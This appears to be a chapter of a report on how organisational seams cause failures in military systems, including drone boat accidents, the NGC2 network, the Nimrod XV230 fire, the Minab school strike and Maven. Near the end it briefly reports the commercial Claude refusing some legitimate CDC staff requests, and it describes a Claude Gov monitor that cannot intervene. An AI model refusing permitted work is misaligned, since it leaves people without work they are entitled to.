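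A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had released that lock by mistakenly sending the drone a message. L3Harris pointed out that the operator was not its employee. The Navy was vaguer in public. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

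"Human error" is accurate but doesn't explain why one mistaken message from the shore could unlock a boat under tow. In STAMP's terms, the dock operator took an action that was unsafe in that situation, and the towboat's captain, who could see the danger, had no way to stop the drone. Later fixes added a physical button on the boats to block accidental commands (a constraint) and a prominent display of each boat's mode (feedback). Neither change would by itself enable the software to recognise a towline or give the captain a stop control.

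The following month, in a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one of them stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, another boat hit it on the starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos and published them with an investigation, which Dawn carried as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports that, from its appearance, the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it a BlackSea GARC. Neither report says whose software was driving the GARC.

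One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. The source's claim is consistent with Manson's account of the June accident, in which the mistaken message caused damage because of how the connected systems handled it. There is not enough public information about the July collision to say which connection failed, or whether the moving boat detected the other one.

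In an earlier test, in May 2025, the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's software, but boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Idling is a reasonable response for a boat operating alone, but during the exercise it made the boats obstacles to other vessels, and crews towed them in through the night until nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal obtained the follow-up report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the newspaper's account. Four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said that the exercise had been handled safely. Anduril called its difficulties typical of weapons development and denied that they pointed to underlying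 flaws, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and nobody has publicly explained the pause. Dawn also reports that the Navy office that buys drone boats came under review and faced possible closure. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline.

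Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the systems could and could not do. Tests are the place to learn this, so the accidents do not show that the Navy should not have been testing. But the companies also had something to learn from one another, and according to Manson, the rivals were to start sharing safety lessons only after the June accident.

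### An Army network with many suppliers

The US Army is joining far more parts than the Navy was. Its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through live data. In July 2025 the Army awarded a $100 million prototype contract to a team led by Anduril. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists the other members as Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise, Microsoft, Palantir, Research Innovations and Striveworks.

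On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the official responsible for authorising the prototype, called in an internal memo for treating it as "very high risk". Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, could not see what users were doing, and "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Some applications from outside companies had never gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

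The published passages do not explain why the Army could not verify the software. It may have lacked the source code, the tools, the staff or the time. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage, in which Chiulli describes "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". This suggests that lack of time was at least part of the reason. Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

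Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process that helped the programme office and the supplier sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and reduce them. Pomerleau reports that the Army says it has mitigated several of the risks. It is reasonable to read this as a case where the feedback process worked, because an official with the authority to object found the problems early in a prototype's life and objected plainly, and by the Army's account the programme office and the supplier then acted on them.

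Palantir replied that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". This could be true without invalidating Chiulli's rating, which covered the whole platform together with the outside applications it hosted. A user might be able to open files above his clearance even if Palantir's code had no flaw. Each company can vouch only for its own part, so someone else has to assess the combined system.

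By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Lattice. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had chosen Anduril that June to lead work on the layer through which the applications share data, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army has also turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements.

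These measures address much of the memo, but they mostly examine applications one at a time. Forty applications make 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Many pairs never exchange anything, but if one program leaves the time out of a position report, another may treat a half-hour-old position as current. A scan of one program will not reveal this. Security measures can also create hazards in battle. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. If other software had been relying on that application for the positions of friendly troops, whoever was directing fire would have lost that information. Axios does not report what the application did, so this is a possible fault for the Army's testers to investigate, not a known one.

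Exercises with real units can reveal some of these problems. Soldiers trying an earlier version of the tablet software had to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles, and the vendors changed the login after the soldiers' commanders pressed them. At an exercise in 2026, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their new tablets, which a developer could not have learned from a code scan. There is also a case for moving quickly. Army officials in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* call moving too slowly the biggest risk to national security, and soldiers can't help correct a prototype that never reaches their unit.

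### Do systems copy the organisations that make them?

In his 1968 article *How Do Committees Invent?*, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations can only produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Two teams have to talk to agree on how their parts will connect, so if they do not talk, the parts will tend to connect poorly or not at all. This is one reason problems might be concentrated where one company's work meets another's. Conway gave the example of a research organisation that assigned five people to one compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. He also described two military services that were ordered to develop a common weapon and "with great effort" produced a copy of their organisation chart.

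*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016), by Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin, tested "Conway's law" by reviewing 142 empirical studies of whether technical dependencies match organisational ties. Studies of single firms and of whole industries mostly found that they did, though with plenty of exceptions. Open collaborative projects, most of them in software, often did not fit the pattern. Volunteers who had never met and had no common employer built closely connected programs, because everyone could see the code and the record of changes to it. Conway's law is therefore a strong tendency in ordinary companies, but visible shared work can weaken it.

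Mirroring, or dividing work along technical lines, saves people from having to know everything, and it works well in an industry with stable interfaces. According to Colfer and Baldwin, it becomes a trap when the technology is changing fast, because the interfaces then need to change and nobody is responsible for noticing. They recommend that firms in fast-changing industries keep enough expertise about their suppliers' parts to foresee problems.

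There is some evidence that an organisation's structure affects the faults in its products as well as their design. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tried to predict which components of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail after release. They used facts about the people who had worked on each component, such as how many there were, how many had left and how far apart they sat in the hierarchy. These facts predicted failures better than measurements of the code did. The study covered one product inside one company, where engineers on different teams could look up each other's code. If anything, the effect is likely to be larger between separate firms such as BlackSea and L3Harris, but nobody has published an equivalent study for weapons.

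Conway's idea explains where the drone boats' problem arose better than it explains why. Any boat with a hull from one company and software from another will have a join between the two. The danger arose because different people were responsible for the towing procedure, the safety lock and the 80-metre rule, and apparently none of them had the job of considering all three together.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

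Safety engineers try to prevent this by giving each hazard an owner, a person or office with the duty, information and authority to control it. They record the result in a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case lists the hazards, with an assessment of how serious and how likely each one is, and describes what prevents it. A safety case can also make matters worse if each organisation takes it as proof that another has analysed the hazards.

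Joining separately built parts created a fatal hazard in a British reconnaissance aircraft that had no AI on board. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed section of the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to start the others (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Engineers had added the equipment for refuelling in the air in 1982, for the Falklands War. The danger came largely from having the duct, the later modifications and the fuel system close together.

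Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the accident had been avoidable and that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had been the best chance to avoid it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary of what each of the three organisations that worked on the safety case did.

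BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, finding and assessing the hazards. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was complete, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) office that managed the aircraft, was the customer and carried out the third phase. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task with too little supervision, and it signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. When it later reviewed the outstanding hazards itself, it classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

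QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser but never clarified what that role required. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

Everyone also began by assuming the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption turned the safety case into a documentation exercise. People who expect to find no hazards do not look very hard for them, and neither do checkers who share that expectation. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to figures from the review repeated in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

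The Nimrod arrangement looked safer than it was because three organisations were involved. The customer and its adviser both signed for reports they had not properly read. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation would miss a given hazard one time in ten. If they worked independently, all three would miss it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third trusted the first instead of checking, all three would miss it one time in ten, and anyone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

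This was partly a failure of communication, but more a failure of coordination, because each party left the judgement about the fire hazard to another. BAE withheld the number of open hazards at the meeting, and someone might have objected if it had announced it. But the other two organisations had the reports, which listed the hazards as open.

BAE at first said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Within a day of the publication of Haddon-Cave's review, BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its own internal procedures and apologised unreservedly in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). Haddon-Cave's own description was much harsher: he called the safety case a story of "incompetence,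 complacency, and cynicism".

*The Nimrod Review* blames reorganisation and cost-cutting at the Ministry of Defence as well as the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case. It concludes that these changes drew attention away from airworthiness. The ministry had a target of reducing the output costs of its logistics organisation by 20 per cent in five years. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod had already warned of too few staff, declining experience and general "perceived overstretch".

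The MOD's *SMP12* (November 2007) shows how dividing up safety work can leave a gap even in the written procedure. An author, who may work for the contractor, writes the safety case report. Experts and other interested parties review it against what they know, an independent auditor confirms that everyone followed the process, and an official with delegated authority approves it. Each step is sensible, but an auditor who checks only the process can pass a report that is wrong about the aircraft. The experts therefore have to catch the error, and they may assume that the author knows best.

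The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave (2009) particularly welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority and a system of "duty holders". The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British guidance on safety cases for military aircraft, now makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks of its own activity. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short and "home-grown", so that the people who run the risk would write the argument and understand it. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists these principles.

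Much of this applies to AI. A military model may go into a system whose other parts are decades older, and each party may assume that another has checked how the parts work together. A long record of use can also create false confidence, particularly if it comes from a different version or a different kind of mission. The AI case is harder because a supplier can replace a language model overnight, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude required, whereas the Nimrod's duct stayed in place for decades, where anyone who opened the right panel could see it. After a replacement, the safety case may cover a model that is no longer in the system.

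### Why integrators may stay silent

An integrator is often the first to see that two parts do not fit, or that nobody is responsible for a hazard, but it may not say so. Müller and colleagues describe integrators as being in a "sandwich position", dependent on developers for technical information and on higher-ranking users for their work. The difference in rank can lead to what they call employee silence, in which people keep their worries to themselves. This can happen at any stage, from the first discussions to maintenance years later.

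Integrators also have trouble producing evidence to support their objections. An integrator with five very senior users cannot show half of them one version of a screen and half another and count the mistakes, as a company with a million customers can. By the time it has learned their habits, a new government may have replaced them. The integrator then has only its own judgement to set against that of someone more powerful, who may want something simpler. In a military planning project in 2003, users kept asking for "one simple way" to enter their statements and avoided the software's richer method. An integrator that gives such users what they ask for may have to leave out the doubts and conditions attached to an answer.

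Integrators have little incentive to do the job well, because nobody notices when they do. When something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error", as Müller and colleagues observe in an earlier version of the paper. This spares the integrator some blame, but it also means that few investigators ask what the integrator knew, and few organisations learn to listen to integrators in future.

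Their argument is theoretical. They did not interview integrators or count how often integrators kept quiet. They acknowledge that integrators have some power to insist, because integrators have rare skills and the system cannot work properly without them, but they leave open how far integrators could or should use that power.

An integrator such as Anduril, with a contract worth up to $20 billion and its own software at the centre of the Army's network, is in a stronger position than a consultant whom a minister can dismiss. But a large company has other reasons to be careful about what it admits. Palantir's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the day that Reuters reported the NGC2 memo, although the company said that its platform had no vulnerabilities. A manager deciding whether to put an awkward finding in writing would know that its disclosure could be followed by a similar fall.

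Chiulli could write bluntly because objecting was part of the job. That wasn't true of the four sailors in the May exercise, whose comments were unusual for a routine follow-up report. They warned about Anduril's software, but the drone that capsized a towboat the following month was running L3Harris's.

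## When a warning does not reach the decision: the Minab school strike

A written warning does little good if the people who need it use different software from the person who wrote it. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at a site in Minab, in southern Iran. US databases listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), but one of its buildings had become a primary school, Shajareh Tayyebeh. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, at least two missiles hit the school while children were waiting for their parents to pick them up.

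The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and may have wanted to shift blame to another office. Satellite images, the school's website and the work of outside groups provide firmer evidence about the building and the dead.

The casualty figures differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. In April the Minab prosecutor cut the official count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military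 hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The 168 may be the earlier official total, mistaken for the number of children. Shajareh Tayyebeh, which many reports call a girls' school, taught boys and girls on separate floors, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

### A note in a separate system

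The school building used to belong to the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and playground markings. The school was also easy to find online. Reuters found a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the children (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

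Accounts of the analyst's note differ. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A colleague who read only about changes such as a new wall and a new entrance would still have to work out what the building was. According to Bloomberg, the note stayed in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database.

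That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it, and people still enter much of its information by hand. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article, at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. An automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were already 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had also been a fairly low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

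Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". To revalidate a target, staff might compare its entry with a recent image of the site. Or they might only confirm that the file is complete and that an IRGC base is still worth attacking, which they could do every year without noticing that the building was a school. Nobody has explained publicly which kind of review staff carried out.

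Old pictures cannot be the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the entrances and the playground were all there. Someone trying to identify the building from such an image would have had a fair chance of seeing a school, but had little reason to try if they already believed it was part of a naval base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly argues that the changes were subtle and that reviewers were unlikely to doubt the label unless they compared new images with older ones.

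The unread note was a communication failure, but officials had also known for years that the database was deficient and had tolerated it. In his letter, Kaine asks why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", which would be a different failure because it implies that someone had received them. He also asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a doubtful target, which is a more useful question. If there was a procedure, the analyst may not have known about it or may have used it without result. If there was none, writing the note may have been all the analyst could do. In either case, a link between the two systems would have helped if somebody with the authority to change the entry had read the note.

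### Warnings that commanders bypassed

According to Common Dreams, CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that senior officials had received other warnings, which said the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Two of CNN's three sources for the warnings said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked for comment.

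Such an alert shows that an entry is old, but not what is wrong with it. The message about "very long run times" that Patriot users received in 1991 had a similar weakness. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to pick out Minab. They would have had to order a review of every flagged entry, and CNN's sources say analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

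Rechecking the targets that carried an alert might not have taken very long. If, for example, 600 of the first day's targets carried one and an analyst needed two hours to recheck each, the work would have taken 1,200 hours, or one 40-hour week for 30 people. The real number of alerts and the time needed per target are not public, but The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands.

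If CNN's sources are right, the commanders chose to bypass the alerts. They did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that they were relying on old information. They accepted the risk when they could have ordered a check or left the doubtful sites until later. There may have been a good reason to attack naval bases in the first hours, before boats could leave them. But that reason does not apply to every building in an old compound, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war.

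In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It concluded that the attackers aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that their failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Evidence that commanders had dismissed alerts about old data would support this conclusion, though a commander who had received hundreds of identical alerts could answer that none of them identified this building. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

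Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a narrower criticism in March, before CNN reported the alerts. It argued that using outdated intelligence was enough to show that the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

### Checks that nobody may have ordered

American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting in the opening strikes of a new campaign. If staff did vet the site, the check was weak, because they approved a school that had its own website.

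Albergotti describes a further review in the last day or two before a strike. People look over each target again, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure has a weakness, because the software is good at detecting changes but is used only after a person has noticed something odd.

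Several organisations could have caught the error. The DIA supplied the code that marked the building as a military target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could have supplied newer satellite images, which intelligence officers are supposed to use to update old DIA data. Officers at Central Command turned the data they received into coordinates and were responsible for checking it. According to The New York Times, many officers would have shared the duty to verify the target, so each could have assumed, as the Nimrod's checkers did, that someone else had done it.

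A similar failure happened without AI in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA gave the military data on a building in Belgrade that it took for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

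Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Commanders can be at fault for skipping a check even if the service has left them short of people to carry it out.

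If each office thought that another had checked the site, Minab was a coordination failure, as Belgrade was. If a commander knew that nobody had vetted the target and approved it anyway, the strike was another decision to accept the risk. The public evidence does not show which happened, and the answer may differ between the officers involved.

### What Maven did

In March 2026 officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Minab was a "deliberate" target, a fixed site planners had selected in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

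Bloomberg's account in September gave Maven a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said the Minab entry went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on the software. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

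These accounts are mostly compatible. The data was wrong before Maven processed it, and Maven then recommended the site for attack. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on how people used the software than the officials who spoke in March. They took part in the review and spoke after investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike, while the March officials were describing preliminary findings. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and a command can benefit from putting part of the blame on software.

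If Bloomberg's sources are right, some users thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir, which made it, thought the government was. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. Each side could then have done its job as it understood it while nobody looked for old entries. In the Minab case, some users seem to have made a wrong assumption about the design, whereas in the Patriot cases the designers made one about the users. Palantir could have corrected the users only if it knew what they believed. It employs several former senior officers, including some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so it may have had people in a position to find out.

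This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report, because if alerts about stale records were already on the screen, it is unclear why anyone would expect Maven to flag those records. The alerts may have appeared in a separate program and not carried over into Maven, so that people who saw only Maven's list took the lack of an alert as a good sign. Or the people who saw the alerts may not have been the ones who trusted Maven. Only the investigators' report is likely to settle this.

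Nobody has shown publicly that Claude, the language model then inside Maven, handled this target. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets. Neither connects Claude to the Minab entry. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

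Maven may have mattered most by speeding up targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmations. Even if Maven worked exactly as Palantir intended, letting planners propose ten times as many targets with the same number of people checking them would leave each target with a tenth of the attention.

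Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That supports Albergotti's view that software could help prevent such mistakes, but only if somebody has set it up to do so. The new functions might still have missed the school if they had no access to the 2019 note, a recent image or a public map.

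### Fewer people looking for mistakes

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

One office that lost staff was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had set up at the direction of Congress in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre from updating the no-strike lists. He said that when he worked there, it was well known that the lists were out of date.

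On 13 May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. The fullest account of the findings is an opinion article by Etan Mabourakh (2026), a strong critic of the administration. The Inspector General found that all eleven of the plan's objectives were now "at risk" and that the centre, which the law requires the department to have, lacked key staff and leaders. Officers of the Joint Staff, which advises the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Inspector General that the cuts harmed readiness and raised the risk of civilian casualties.

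The cuts did not cause the error, but they made it less likely that anyone would catch it in time. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but that is probably too strong. The wrong entry was already years old when Hegseth took office in 2025, and nobody had corrected it while there were more people to do so. A team of ten at Central Command might also have overlooked one building among thousands. But the school had a website, so somebody updating a no-strike list could have found it, and adding it to the list would have given planners a warning that did not depend on the analyst's note.

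### Who has seen the findings

The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. Cohen reports that staff had finished these within a week of the Minab strike, and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which Cohen's three sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

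A US official told CNN that the first two stages had shown that the strike needed a thorough investigation by people outside Central Command and the agencies involved. The Pentagon meant this investigation to replace the third stage, and the official said the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead and a DIA review could have served as evidence.

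The official's explanation is partly convincing. The DIA had supplied the faulty data, so it should not have judged the mistake itself. But its analysts could have set out what the old images showed and left the question of fault to others. CNN's sources suspected another motive. About a year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about the damage from American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The DIA had begun that review without an express request from Central Command because it assumed this was its job. The agency's director later lost his post. After that, the DIA had good reason to wait for an order, and it received none after the Minab strike. Whatever the motive, the official described leaving out the third stage as a deliberate choice.

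The separate investigation's findings went to Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, the command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, and only a handful of officers could see it. There can be good reasons to protect witnesses, who may say less if they expect their words to circulate. But without learning who had said what, a commander still choosing targets in Iran would have benefited from knowing that a note about a site could be in a tool with no link to the target database, or that Maven did not flag old records. The sources also said that the Pentagon and Central Command were using classification to keep other parts of the military from seeing even basic planning details that had previously been shared widely.

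The US official attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. In October Bloomberg reported a different reason for the latest delay. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg story, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The report reportedly found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI.

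Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. He said in June that "mistakes are made", but around the start of July he told reporters that he did not think the United States had done it. By early December 2026, nine months after the strike, there was still no sign of the Pentagon's report. By contrast, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month.

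## What suppliers know about how their systems are used

Anthropic's language model, Claude, was part of Maven on the day American forces hit the school in Minab, but Anthropic has no records of its own that would show whether Claude was used for that target. The company cannot see what military users type into the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Many suppliers of military software have similarly limited knowledge of how their products are used, and the armed forces often cannot inspect the inner workings of the products they buy.

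### What hides use from a supplier

Classification is the most obvious barrier. An error report that includes a secret image is itself secret, so engineers without a security clearance can't read it. Even engineers with a clearance have to show a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information.

Resale also makes it harder for developers to see how their models are used. A developer often supplies its model to an integrator, which sells the finished system to the military. Because the integrator holds the contract, users send their complaints to it, and it decides what to pass on to the developer. Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor.

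What a supplier knows also depends on whose computers run the software. When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, the conversation passes through servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A military customer can instead run its own copy. Once Claude is installed on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

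A contract can bar a supplier from looking at data stored on its own machines. Governments ask for such terms because they don't want a foreign company, or even a domestic one, reading their files.

Suppliers can act on problems they hear about. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic heard about this and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. But a refusal is easy to notice and gives the user a reason to complain. If a model on a secret network gives a plausible wrong answer, the user may never notice the error, and the developer won't learn of it.

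### What the buyer cannot inspect

Under American defence procurement rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. The government can generally use, change and share the code as it likes if it paid for all the development, but its rights are much narrower if the company paid. For commercial products, the military normally accepts the same licence as other customers, which lets it run the program but rarely includes the source code.

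Companies have good reasons to keep their training methods and source code secret. A rival could learn a great deal from the training methods, and a source code leak cannot be undone. But this secrecy makes the military depend on the supplier for facts about its own equipment. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office named missing technical data among the problems holding back maintenance of the F-35 fighter. The Army official who rated the NGC2 prototype "very high risk" complained that the Army could not verify the software's security.

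Owning the code would help the military less with a language model, because nobody can tell from the code where a learned model stops being reliable. The developer's records would be more useful, such as those showing what data the model was trained on, which tests it failed and what the engineers did about the failures. A company can treat these records as trade secrets too, and a licence to run the model doesn't entitle the customer to see them.

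### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Claude Gov has run on the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

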